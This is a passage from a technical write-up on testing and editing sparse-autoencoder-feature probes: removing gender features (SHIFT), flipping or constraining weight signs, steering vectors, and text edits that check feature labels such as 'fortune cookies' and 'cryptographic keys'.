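| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Removing the features lowered the classifier's accuracy by almost seven percentage points on people like those in the training set. A researcher with only ordinary test data would have seen this drop and might have put the features back. But the same removal raised accuracy by 60 points on female professors and male nurses. The classifier trained on balanced data also scored only 92.4% on people who fit the pattern, so the drop seems to come from no longer using gender.

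Retraining could have undone the improvement, because gender still predicted the training classes perfectly and the classifier could have used any remaining trace of it. But the match with gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%. The retrained classifier therefore doesn't seem to have relied on near-copies of the removed features, presumably because those 55 features covered most of the gender information it could use.

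Marks and colleagues also chose 55 features without human judgment, using the balanced data to measure which ones mattered most for gender. This gave the same 88.5% accuracy on occupation, but only 62.9% in the worst group. Choosing features by reading them therefore worked at least as well as choosing them with balanced data, which a researcher facing a real shortcut might not have. However, Marks and colleagues had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves, so they knew what to look for when they read the features.

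### Deleting the gendered words instead

Critics object that the shortcut is too simple to show that SHIFT is useful. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new probe on the remaining text. On the balanced data, its accuracy was 93.7% on occupation and 89.2% in the worst group. This was about the same as SHIFT with retraining, but didn't require a sparse autoencoder. That probe used activations from an early layer of Pythia-70M. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same approach reached 86.5%, still far better than the original classifier.

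Results from Karvonen and colleagues support the objection. They repeated the experiment and removed features from different parts of Pythia-70M:

| Features removed from | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| The embedding and all later layers | 88% |
| The embedding only | 86% |
| The later layers only | 84% |

The embedding is the model's first step, which turns each token into numbers regardless of the tokens around it. An embedding feature can therefore respond to "she" or "Mrs." but not to anything that depends on context. Removing only the embedding features brings nearly all the improvement, so the original classifier mostly relied on particular words.

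Deleting words requires knowing which ones to delete, while SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. In principle, though, a person could find gender on the list of 67 features and then delete the gendered words. The experiment also doesn't show that SHIFT can remove a shortcut that isn't tied to particular words, such as a tendency to agree with the user. When a surprising feature does respond to particular words, deleting them is an easy check to run alongside removing the feature.

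### A benchmark based on SHIFT

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of how well different sparse autoencoders separate concepts. It gives each autoencoder the score

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept − original accuracy)

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means that removal closed the whole gap. By this measure, Marks and colleagues' result without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

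Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human judge. It sees the five texts that activate a feature most strongly and the five tokens that the feature promotes most, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept. Karvonen and colleagues compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples and adjusted the instructions. After the adjustments, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is modest for such familiar concepts. They also found that Claude tended to give related features a 0, so they treat a feature as related if its rating is 1 or more.

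A second version of the benchmark replaces the judge with a separate probe trained to predict the shortcut, such as gender, and removes the features that matter most to that probe. This is faster but requires data already labeled for the shortcut. The best way to choose features may depend on the bias. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found that choosing them by their effect worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions in Gemma 2 9B, while choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

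Better autoencoders made removal easier. In Karvonen and colleagues' replication, removing features from a newer autoencoder in one layer of Pythia-70M brought accuracy on occupation to 90%. Removing features from older autoencoders throughout the model brought it to 88%.

In the larger Gemma 2 2B, a probe trained on the same kind of biased data to distinguish professors from nurses matched profession 86% of the time on balanced data and gender only 64%. The probe had little gender bias to remove, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task and removed profession features to make it better at predicting gender. At best, this raised its accuracy on gender to 83% and lowered its accuracy on profession to 65%.

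The training settings also mattered. With a large batch size, meaning many examples per weight update, the Gemma probe's accuracy on gender was below 55%. With smaller batches, it used more of both signals. Probes trained on the same data can therefore rely on a shortcut to different degrees, so anyone who retrains a probe with new settings needs to run the removal test again.

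## Flipping a weight's sign

When a weight seems to have the wrong sign, Zuiderveld also suggests multiplying it by −1 instead of deleting the feature. For the fortune-cookie feature, this would change the weight from −0.0155 to +0.0155, so the feature would count in favor of a text being about AI.

### Twice the change of a removal

Zeroing a weight w takes away the feature's contribution, wx, and flipping the weight replaces it with −wx:

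change from removal = 0 − wx = −wx
change from flip = −wx − wx = −2wx

At an activation of 10, removing the fortune-cookie feature raises the score by 0.155, as before, and flipping the sign of its weight raises the score by 0.31. A sentence that scored 0.20 would score 0.355 after the removal, which is below the 0.5 cutoff, but 0.51 after the flip, which is above it.

Flipping a weight's sign moves every score twice as far as setting the weight to zero, and only for that reason may it change more answers. It provides no new information about how much the probe depends on the feature, because you can calculate the results of both edits from each text's score and the feature's contribution to it.

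Flipping a weight that is already the best one for the test data adds four times as much squared error as zeroing it. If such a weight is multiplied by c while the other weights stay fixed, the extra error is proportional to (1 − c)², which is 1 for zeroing (c = 0) and 4 for flipping (c = −1).

Removing a feature makes sense if its link to the target class disappears where the probe will be used, while flipping its weight makes sense if the link reverses there. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia example comes close to justifying a flip, because asthma lowers the risk of dying under intensive care and raises it without hospital care. But the increase in risk without care need not match the decrease with it. If asthma had a weight of −0.5 in a logistic regression, it would multiply the odds of dying by 0.61, and the flipped weight would multiply them by 1.65. The true multiplier without the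 extra care could be 1.1 or 5, and finding it would require records of asthmatic patients who didn't receive that care.

Even when a link does reverse, removing the weight can be better than flipping its sign. If the original weight is w and the reversed link is only a third as strong, the best new weight is −w/3, which is closer to zero than to −w. By squared error, flipping beats removal only if the best new weight has the opposite sign and is more than half as large as the original.

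Testing a sign flip requires texts from the setting where the probe will be used, with reliable target classes. Only texts that activate the feature are useful, because the flip doesn't change the probe's score on any others. If the feature is active on one text in 100, 1,000 texts yield about ten useful ones.

The hypothesis behind flipping the fortune-cookie feature's weight would be that texts about AI activate the feature more than other texts do, but there is no obvious reason to expect that. The weight looked odd because fortune cookies seem irrelevant to AI, which is at most a reason to remove it. If the label is wrong and the feature responds to maxims about people, flipping the sign would make "Patient people finish what they start" count as evidence that a text is about AI.

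### Flipping a suppressor

In the earlier example of suppression, x₁ responds to both topic and formal style (y + s), x₂ responds only to style (s), and the probe gives them weights of +1 and −1. Someone reading the list might well think the weight on x₂ has the wrong sign, because technical texts are often formal and x₂ has a correlation of 0.71 with x₁, a feature that counts in favor of AI.

After the flip, the score is x₁ + x₂ = y + 2s:

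| Kind of text | Original score | x₂ removed | x₂ flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, not about AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informal, about AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal, not about AI | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Formal, about AI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

Removing the weight leaves informal texts about AI tied with formal texts about other things. Flipping its sign puts them in the wrong order, because the original weight cancelled the effect of style and the flipped weight doubles it.

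### Refitting with a sign constraint

Flipping a weight by hand leaves all the other weights at values that suited the old one. A safer method is to refit the whole probe without allowing a negative weight for that feature. With squared or logistic error and an L1 or L2 penalty, the training objective is convex, so it rises steadily as the weight moves away from its best value. If that value is negative, the best permitted weight is exactly zero.

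Constraining a single feature is therefore the same as deleting it and refitting the rest. Its weight never flips, because any positive weight fits the training data worse than zero does. In the style example, the refit gives x₂ a weight of zero and lowers x₁'s weight from 1 to 0.5. If you constrain several features at once, one of them may end up with the opposite sign, but only if that improves the fit given the other constraints.

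The permitted sign can come from the data instead of the label. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) propose uniLasso, which first fits each feature on its own. It then combines these one-feature predictions using an L1 penalty and no negative weights, so each feature either keeps the sign it had alone or drops out. They argue that with many features, many models have about the same error, so it makes sense to choose an interpretable one.

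One of their datasets has 559 biological markers measured in 81 people, 61 of whom had cancer. The lasso kept 12 markers, two of which changed sign. One had a coefficient of −0.34 when fitted alone and +6.25 in the lasso, and the other went from 1.81 to −6.27. Both were only weakly related to cancer on their own, so their weights depended on which other markers were in the model. UniLasso kept nine markers and made three errors on the test data, compared with the lasso's four. But only two markers appeared on both lists, so a list with consistent signs isn't necessarily the only good one.

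Models with fewer variables tend to have fewer of these reversals. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) counted far fewer sign changes in lasso models of yes-or-no outcomes than in those of continuous outcomes, and attributed this to the yes-or-no models having fewer variables.

The constraint does badly when a feature is a suppressor. Chatterjee and colleagues simulate an outcome equal to x₁ − 0.5x₂ plus noise, where x₂ is x₁ plus noise of its own, and uniLasso's test error is about twice the lasso's. They describe x₂'s own association with the outcome as positive. With the settings they give, however, it is exactly zero, which makes x₂ a suppressor like formal writing. The same settings give the cost of each way of treating x₂, if we ignore errors in estimating the weights:

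| Treatment of x₂ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Keep its weight of −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Delete it and refit x₁ | 0.50 |
| Set its weight to zero | 0.75 |
| Flip its weight to +0.5 | 2.25 |

Chatterjee and colleagues note that the user would notice the problem from the high cross-validation error. The constrained refit is therefore a useful check on a surprising weight. If the refit does much worse in cross-validation, the original sign probably helped prediction, for example by cancelling unwanted variation.

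However, a constraint based on each feature's individual association with the outcome doesn't remove shortcuts. In the pneumonia data, asthma by itself was associated with a lower risk of death, so uniLasso could still give it a negative weight.

### Choosing flips by their test score

Flipping each weight and keeping the flips that raise accuracy on the validation sentences can overfit to those sentences. With 82 features, there are about 5 trillion trillion combinations of signs, and some will do well on any small validation set by luck.

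Trying one flip at a time is already risky. By the counts inferred earlier, Zuiderveld's probe gets 3 of 26 validation sentences wrong. Suppose 20 of the 82 flips each move one sentence, chosen at random, across the cutoff. Each of those 20 flips has a 3 in 26 chance of correcting a mistake, so there is a 91% chance that at least one raises the accuracy from 88.5% to 92.3% purely by luck.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that a held-out set gives a valid estimate of accuracy only if the classifier is independent of it. Once someone uses the set to choose between classifiers, the chosen one starts to fit chance patterns in the set. This is harder to correct when each choice depends on earlier results, as when someone keeps one sign flip and then looks for another. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem. *The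 Generic Holdout* (2018) constructs a case of this kind and notes that the failure remains even if each hypothesis is tested on a different random subset of the data.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to let a program control access to the held-out set. If a result on the training data also holds on the held-out data, the program reports only that the two agree, which reveals very little about the held-out examples. For one surprising weight, it is simpler to decide on the flip in advance and test it once on new texts.

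### Steering with the probe's weights

Zuiderveld's steering vector is the sum of the features' decoder directions, each multiplied by its weight in the probe:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Steering at strength k adds kv to the model's activation, so each feature direction dⱼ gets the coefficient kwⱼ. Removing feature j changes v by −wⱼdⱼ, and flipping the sign of its weight changes v by −2wⱼdⱼ.

Zuiderveld ran the model at strength −2000 to push it away from AI. The minus sign reverses every weight, so features that counted against AI were added and features that counted for it were subtracted:

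| Feature | Weight | Coefficient at strength −2000 |
|---|---|---|
| innovation and new technology | +0.0474 | −94.8 |
| software architecture | +0.0261 | −52.2 |
| "Blas" and "laser" | −0.0213 | +42.6 |
| fortune cookies and related superstitions | −0.0155 | +31.0 |
| relationships and complex emotions | −0.0155 | +31.0 |

Flipping the fortune-cookie weight would have changed its coefficient from +31 to −31.

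When asked what it was, the model produced "a woman of the sea, a woman of the moon" and continued in the same way with stars, wind and fire. Its answer about how it worked mentioned a secret code and a rainbow. When asked whether it was an AI, it still answered yes, then added that it was female and belonged to a group called the "A.M.I."

Zuiderveld attributed this to subtracting technology and code while adding emotions and superstitions. The explanation fits some of the text, and a reader could take the moon and the secrets as support for the superstition label. But the run moved 82 features at once, and the fortune-cookie direction accounted for only about 3% of the total absolute weight. The "Blas" and "laser" direction had a larger coefficient, yet it is not a plausible source of the woman of the sea.

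Zuiderveld also reports no control. The repetition may mean that the change was large enough to disrupt the model generally. If so, a random vector of the same length might produce equally odd text. A useful comparison would include the model's normal answers, several random vectors, and the same steering vector without feature 11485. Steering along that feature's direction alone, at several strengths and with both signs, would give more direct evidence of what the feature does.

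Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used a control of this kind. They looked for features whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of words, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezer". In each layer they tested in two models, they removed 100 of these features, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's score for the word that the feature promotes most. They compared this change with the effect of removing a second feature that was active at the same position and changed the activation by the same amount, but promoted no coherent group. Removing the first feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

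Even a well-controlled steering experiment wouldn't settle whether the fortune-cookie label is right, because the label describes the texts that activate the feature. As Liu and Deng point out, a description based on activating texts can't specify what changes when someone suppresses the feature. A feature's inputs and effects therefore need separate tests.

### Probe coefficients and the effects of interventions

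*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a probe's coefficients don't in general determine the size or even the sign of an intervention's effect. Flipping a weight may therefore fail to correct a steering vector, because the weight's sign may not show which way the feature moves the model's output.

They used prompts with short answers, such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and took the log-probability of the right answer as the model's output, F. For each feature, they fitted a one-variable linear probe that predicts F from how far the final token's activation extends along the feature's direction. If an edit changes the activation by Δ, the probe implies a change in output of

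ρ = (average change along the feature's direction) × (probe coefficient)

They compared this with what they call the intervention attribution,

α = average of Δ · ∇F

where ∇F is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt. Because α treats the output as a straight line near each activation, it is most accurate for small edits.

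Observing the model isn't enough to determine α. Suppose two prompts have activations (x, y) of (1, 0) and (3, 0), and outputs 1 and 3. The output could be x, x + 100y or x − 100y. All three formulas fit both prompts, but increasing y would leave the output unchanged under the first, raise it under the second and lower it under the third.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences between activations covered at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. Zuiderveld's 128 sentences cover more, but still at most 127 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B.

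With gradients, the difference between the probe's prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

The first term, s, is the Stein residual. The probe fits one slope across prompts, while an edit's effect depends on the slope at each prompt. These slopes differ when the output is curved.

The second term, c, is the omitted-variable term. Prompts that differ along the feature's direction usually differ in other ways too. The probe's coefficient includes the effects of all these differences, but the edit changes only the feature. In symbols, c = (v − u) · γ, where u is the average edit, v is the change in the whole activation that normally accompanies it, and γ is the average gradient. The pattern v is closely related to Haufe and colleagues' correction.

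The third term, e, is the covariance across prompts between the edit and the gradient. Removing a feature changes the activation most where the feature is most active, and the model may also be more sensitive there. In ordinary steering, the edit is the same for every prompt, so e is zero.

Guo and colleagues give an example that isolates each term:

| Activation | Output F | Edit | ρ | α | Nonzero term |
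|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| Two equal numbers | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | e = −½ |

In the last example, the probe's prediction is correct. Setting the activation to zero changes the output by 0 on one prompt and −1 on the other, an average of −½. The attribution is wrong because the edit is too large for a straight-line estimate. Gradients therefore don't replace running the intervention, especially for an edit as large as Zuiderveld's.

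On real models, however, the gradient predictions did much better. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared both predictions with the measured effect of removing one feature at a time. The gradient prediction had the right sign for 91–97% of the removals with a nonzero effect, depending on the model, and the probe's prediction for only 17–35%.

The low figures don't mean that reversing the probe's sign would usually give the right answer. The probe reads only the final token, while the feature is removed from every token except the first. If a feature is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a disagreement. In a separate comparison with the attribution, both quantities were large enough to matter for 331 combinations of feature and task. Their signs agreed in 217 of these (66%), which is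 better than chance but too low to justify flipping a weight.

The steering results need a similar adjustment. For the features with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs in 21–50% of cases, depending on the model. But noise in the coefficients would by itself produce opposite signs almost half the time. Of the 80 cases in which both numbers were reliably different from zero, 22 still had opposite signs, which is clearer evidence.

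The coefficient's sign can also depend on the probe's other inputs. When Guo and colleagues gave the probe the feature's values at several token positions instead of one, the final-token coefficient changed sign in 108 of 361 cases. Steering at the final token had the same effect whichever probe they used.

Guo and colleagues' probe predicts the model's own output, whereas Zuiderveld's predicts whether a text is about AI. Editing the model's activation can't change what a text is about, so there is no intervention effect to compare a topic weight against. The probe's score also still changes by exactly −wx and −2wx. Their results therefore don't show that the fortune-cookie weight is wrong as part of a classifier.

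Their results matter once someone uses the weight to steer the model. The three-term identity doesn't apply directly to a topic probe, because it assumes the probe's target comes from the model's output. But the argument from the toy case still holds, because we can't learn from texts and their topics how the model responds to changes that never occur among those texts. A topic probe also has less relevant training data than Guo and colleagues' probe, which learned from the model's output and still often got the sign wrong.

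Even if a steering vector works as a whole, its individual weights may not be right either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe direction that changes a model's behavior and examines whether the features most closely aligned with it cause the effect. Guo and colleagues cite it among the studies finding that a feature's activations need not predict the effect of intervening on the feature. To justify flipping the fortune-cookie weight in a steering vector, one would need to steer with the original and flipped versions and compare the outputs.

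## Editing the text to tell the two faults apart

Zeroing a weight or flipping its sign changes the probe without using the feature's label. To use the label, one edits a text by adding or deleting exactly what the label names, keeps the rest fixed, and records the feature's activation and the probe's score before and after. The sentence tests of the fortune-cookie label recorded only activations, so they couldn't show how the probe responds to the concept.

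### The four outcomes

An edit can change many features at once. For a linear probe on features, the change in score splits exactly into two parts:

change in score = wⱼ × (change in feature j) + (the sum of the same products for all other features)

Suppose we change Zuiderveld's training sentence "Neural networks learn patterns from data" to "Neural networks learn patterns from fortune-cookie data", and the last-token activation of feature 11485 rises from 0 to 10 while the score falls by 0.20. The feature accounts for −0.0155 × 10 = −0.155 of that change, and the other features for the remaining −0.045.

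There are four possible outcomes:

| Feature's activation | Probe's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The label holds for this edit, and the probe responds to the concept |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The label may be wrong |
| Changes | Stays the same | Other features offset this one |
| Stays the same | Changes | Other features carry the concept |

When both change, the cue may still be sound. The edited sentence is still about AI, so the probe is wrong if it now rejects the sentence, but any imperfect cue can cause such mistakes. For example, adding "text me later" to a friendly message might raise its spam score without making it spam, even though texting terms are a sensible sign of spam in text messages. Whether the fortune-cookie cue is spurious depends on how often texts about AI mention fortune cookies in the setting where the probe will be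 used.

When neither the feature's activation nor the probe's output changes, the interpretation depends on whether the edit added the concept or deleted it. If the feature is described as "fortune cookies", adding a mention of them tests whether they are enough to activate it, while deleting the mention tests whether they were what activated it in that text. A feature with two meanings can activate when fortune cookies are added and still get its weight from the other meaning.

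If the feature changes but the score does not, the other features must have moved the score by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the example, they would have added 0.155. Mentioning fortune cookies would then have no net effect on the score, despite the feature's surprising weight. Zeroing that weight would make the probe worse, because the other features would still add 0.155 and mentions of fortune cookies would start to push the score toward AI.

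If editing the concept named in the feature's label changes the probe's score but not the feature's activation, deleting the feature won't stop the probe from responding to that concept. The label may also be wrong, since the feature didn't respond to the edit.

### Other things an edit can change

A last-token probe may not read the token where the feature responds, such as "cookie" in the edited sentence above, so someone who records only the last activation might conclude that the label is wrong. With maximum pooling, deleting one of two mentions of fortune cookies may leave the maximum unchanged.

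Edits also change a text's length and style, and a probe may respond to either. Bricken and colleagues found that adding academic-style wording shifted their classifiers towards "harmless". A control edit helps separate such effects from that of the concept. For the example sentence, the control could be "Neural networks learn patterns from oat-biscuit data", which adds a food name of about the same length in the same place. If the control lowers the score by 0.04 and the fortune-cookie edit lowers it by 0.20, then 0.16 of the fall is due to fortune cookies in particular.

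Almost any edit moves the score a little, so control edits also help show how large a change must be to count. One could make both edits to each of 40 sentences and count a change as real only if it is larger than nearly all the control changes.

### Paraphrasing one feature at a time

Dugan and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on their detectors of AI-written text. They took 500 human texts and 500 AI-written ones from the test data for peer reviews, and the same numbers from COLING, their open-domain dataset. For each text, they listed the active features with non-zero weights and chose up to 50 at random. They then instructed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google language model, to rewrite the text separately for each chosen feature, removing that feature entirely while preserving the meaning, length, tone and every other feature of the style. The main results cover about 16,000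 to 40,000 rewrites per detector.

They then compared the change in score after each rewrite with the change from zeroing the feature in the original text. If the description is right and the rewrite alters nothing else, the two changes should be equal. They also measured how far the activations moved, in units of each feature's average activation, so completely removing a feature would cause a shift of about 1.

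Here are the results before and after they restricted the detectors to features with label scores above 0.7. "Same sign" is the share of features for which rewriting and zeroing moved the score in the same direction, and the last column is the rank correlation between the two changes:

| Texts | Features from | Shift in targeted feature | Shift in other features | Same sign | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
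| Peer reviews | Original autoencoders | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 92.1% → 89.2% | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Peer reviews | Adapted autoencoders | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.19 → 0.12 | 91.3% → 92.4% | 0.74 → 0.80 |
| Peer reviews | Model and autoencoders both adapted | 0.41 → 0.74 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 93.9% → 99.1% | 0.69 → 0.80 |
| Open-domain | Original autoencoders | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 65.0% → 59.9% | 0.36 → 0.41 |
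| Open-domain | Adapted autoencoders | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.23 → 0.14 | 72.9% → 80.8% | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Open-domain | Model and autoencoders both adapted | 0.25 → 0.63 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 68.9% → 73.2% | 0.54 → 0.62 |

The signs agreed for 89–99% of features on peer reviews but only 60–81% on open-domain text. Dugan and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to features for punctuation and sentence boundaries, which are among the most common in the open-domain detectors built on the original language model. A rewrite can seldom remove every full stop without changing the meaning.

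Keeping only well-labelled features raised the rank correlation in all six comparisons. But sign agreement fell for both detectors that used the original autoencoders, the kind used in the fortune-cookie probe. On open-domain text it fell to 59.9%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Filtering also produces a new detector with different features, so these comparisons don't show what better labels would do for the same features.

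Dugan and colleagues also sorted 124 well-labelled features of one peer-review detector into four groups by label score. The rank correlation rose from 0.78 in the lowest group to 0.87 in the highest. Those two groups had only 44 and 29 features, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Results for individual features come close to each of the four outcomes:

| Label, in short | Shift in this feature | Shift in others | Change in AI score, feature zeroed | Change in AI score, text rewritten |
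|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "paper" | 1.04 | 0.04 | +0.219 | +0.229 |
| introductory phrases | 0.09 | 0.26 | −0.148 | −0.039 |
| punctuation at the end of sentences | 0.70 | 0.15 | +0.047 | −0.104 |
| full stops and apostrophes | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.374 | +0.122 |
| "it" followed by a verb | 0.48 | 0.06 | +0.019 | +0.230 |

The "paper" feature behaved as expected from its label. The introductory-phrases feature hardly changed, and neither did the score, so either the feature's label is too vague to guide an edit or the editor didn't follow it. The end-of-sentence punctuation feature changed a lot, but the other features more than offset it, and the score moved in the wrong direction.

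The activation of the feature for full stops and apostrophes barely changed, so nearly all of the change in score came from elsewhere. That small change isn't evidence against the feature's label, because the editor couldn't have removed all the full stops. The "it" feature changed by about half its usual activation, yet the score changed about twelve times as much as it would have if the feature had been zeroed. Removing "it" must have altered other features with larger weights.

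Rank correlation depends only on the order of the features, so it can be high despite such differences in size. The detectors also use maximum pooling, so the editor has to rewrite every strong occurrence of a feature to reduce its activation substantially. This may be one reason the average shifts are well below 1.

The editor can also introduce error, since a detector of AI-written text may raise its score simply because a language model has rewritten the text. Zeroing a feature that counts as evidence of a human author also raises the AI score, so the two changes would have the same sign even if the edit had nothing to do with the label. Of the 18 peer-review features listed as most often targeted, 14 count as evidence of a human author, and the rewrites raised the AI score for all 14. Prompting Gemini to remove something irrelevant from the same texts would show how much of the rise comes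 from rewriting alone.

Gemini also got a longer description and examples of words that activate the feature, in addition to the short label. Someone reading a probe's feature list usually sees only the short label, and a rewrite based on that alone might have missed the feature more often.

### Inserting trigger words

A label for something abstract is harder to test, because one can't add reasoning to a text without adding words. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and picking the features that differ most. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features found this way respond to reasoning or to the wording that goes with it. The final version of the study is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

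They chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text, and repeated this for various models, layers and reasoning datasets. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary 64-token passages. One method put three of these tokens at the start, and others scattered them, substituted them for existing words, or inserted short phrases. They measured effect size as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and for each feature they used the result from the method that worked best.

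In the 14 main experiments, 45–90% of the features responded at least weakly. These are the totals for all 1,400 tests:

| Effect of inserting trigger words | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

Most of the supposed reasoning features respond to wording, but fewer than half respond strongly. The result varies between models. In Gemma 2 2B, the model behind the fortune-cookie probe, only 3 of 200 tests showed a large effect, and about half showed no clear one.

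Ma and colleagues suggest why an autoencoder might learn the wording instead of the reasoning. Suppose a telltale word adds 3 to the activation along one direction, while everything else about the reasoning also has a total strength of 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.3 in each. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.5 from every feature, stopping at zero, the word's feature keeps 2.5 and the other hundred fall to zero. They prove the same point for an idealized autoencoder, which explains how this could happen but doesn't show that it does in a real one.

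They also tested features that had shown a negligible response. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects, then wrote ordinary text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning text that shouldn't. In their example, a complaint beginning with "Okay" about a noisy coffee machine activates a feature, while a passage that starts by assuming x is rational doesn't. Ordinary text counted only if it reached at least half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted only if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind.

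None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature. But the test was severe, since ten rounds of deliberate attempts could probably turn up exceptions to many useful labels. The result also doesn't show how often those exceptions occur in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both reasoning and wording.

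These experiments measured activations but did not measure any probe's score, so they cover only the part of the four-outcome test that checks the label. If someone used one of these features in a probe for reasoning, it would still be worth inserting the feature's trigger words and checking the probe's score, because other features might offset the change in activation.

### The "cryptographic keys" feature

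In one case, a feature about encryption seemed to predict whether a language model would get a person's name right. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The prompts varied in names, places, sentence patterns and the object given. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong.

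They then compared the activations of 24,576 features on the failed and successful prompts. The feature with the largest standardized difference, number 17,491, averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. One of its labels on Neuronpedia is "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", with an average label score of 96 out of 100.

None of the prompts is about encryption. But one of the eight possible objects was "the keys", and the feature was essentially inactive on prompts with any other object:

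| Object in the prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| One of the other seven | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

The label was misleading despite its high score, because the feature is also active on keys unrelated to cryptography. The feature's link with failure was real on these prompts, though, since GPT-2 small does fail when the object is "the keys".

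The feature was working as a detector for the phrase "the keys". A probe using only this feature predicted failure with an AUC of 0.839, and checking only whether a prompt contains the phrase gives 0.838. The phrase occurs in 42 of the 61 failures (68.9%) and is absent from 236 of the 239 successes (98.7%). The second AUC is the average of those two percentages.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first thought the feature might be causing the failures by interfering with the model's choice of name. They ran three controls.

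For the first test, they subtracted the feature from the model's activations at every token and ran the 45 prompts again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. This rules out the simplest causal explanation, but the failures could still depend on several features together or on an earlier layer. The feature could also still help predict failure, since a probe can use a symptom as well as a cause.

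The second control compared probes on features with a probe on the raw activations:

| Input to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 5 features | 0.838 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations | 0.929 |

The raw activations did as well as the features, so the autoencoder made the signal easier to name without improving prediction. The table also shows that the next nine features added nothing to feature 17,491. They probably respond to "the keys" as well, which would help explain why subtracting one of them didn't restore the model's accuracy.

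For the third control, they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, including the original, each producing its own set of 300 prompts. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Three other features ranked first in the other four runs, one of them twice. All three had been in the original top five, with effect sizes of 2.78 to 2.90, compared with 2.93 for feature 17,491. It therefore looks as if changing the seed reordered nearly tied features that were all driven by the same word.

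The feature's weight also depends on which token positions they recorded. They averaged each feature over the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a prompt that ends "gave the keys to". A probe that read only "to" might have given this feature no weight, even though the model would have failed just as often.

Changing only the object, while keeping the names, place and sentence pattern, would test the label more directly. If the feature is active on "the piano keys" but not on "the passwords", it responds to the word "keys" rather than to security. The failures may have another cause. People often say "the keys to the car", so GPT-2 small may be continuing with "the" instead of a name, which the scoring would count as a failure. The published list of the model's answers would show whether this happened. Prompts with another object that often comes before "to the", such as "the answers",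 would test this further. If the model fails on those prompts while feature 17,491 stays inactive, a probe that relies on that feature will miss the failures.

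## Whether reading the list finds faults that simpler checks miss

Testing a label or editing texts takes time, and people start only when an entry in the list looks odd. The list is therefore worth having only if it reveals faults that people would miss with simpler checks, such as reading the mistakes of an ordinary probe on raw activations or counting words in each class. Some of the best evidence comes from two faults that researchers first found through features and then looked for again without using features.

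### Wrong target classes in a grammar dataset

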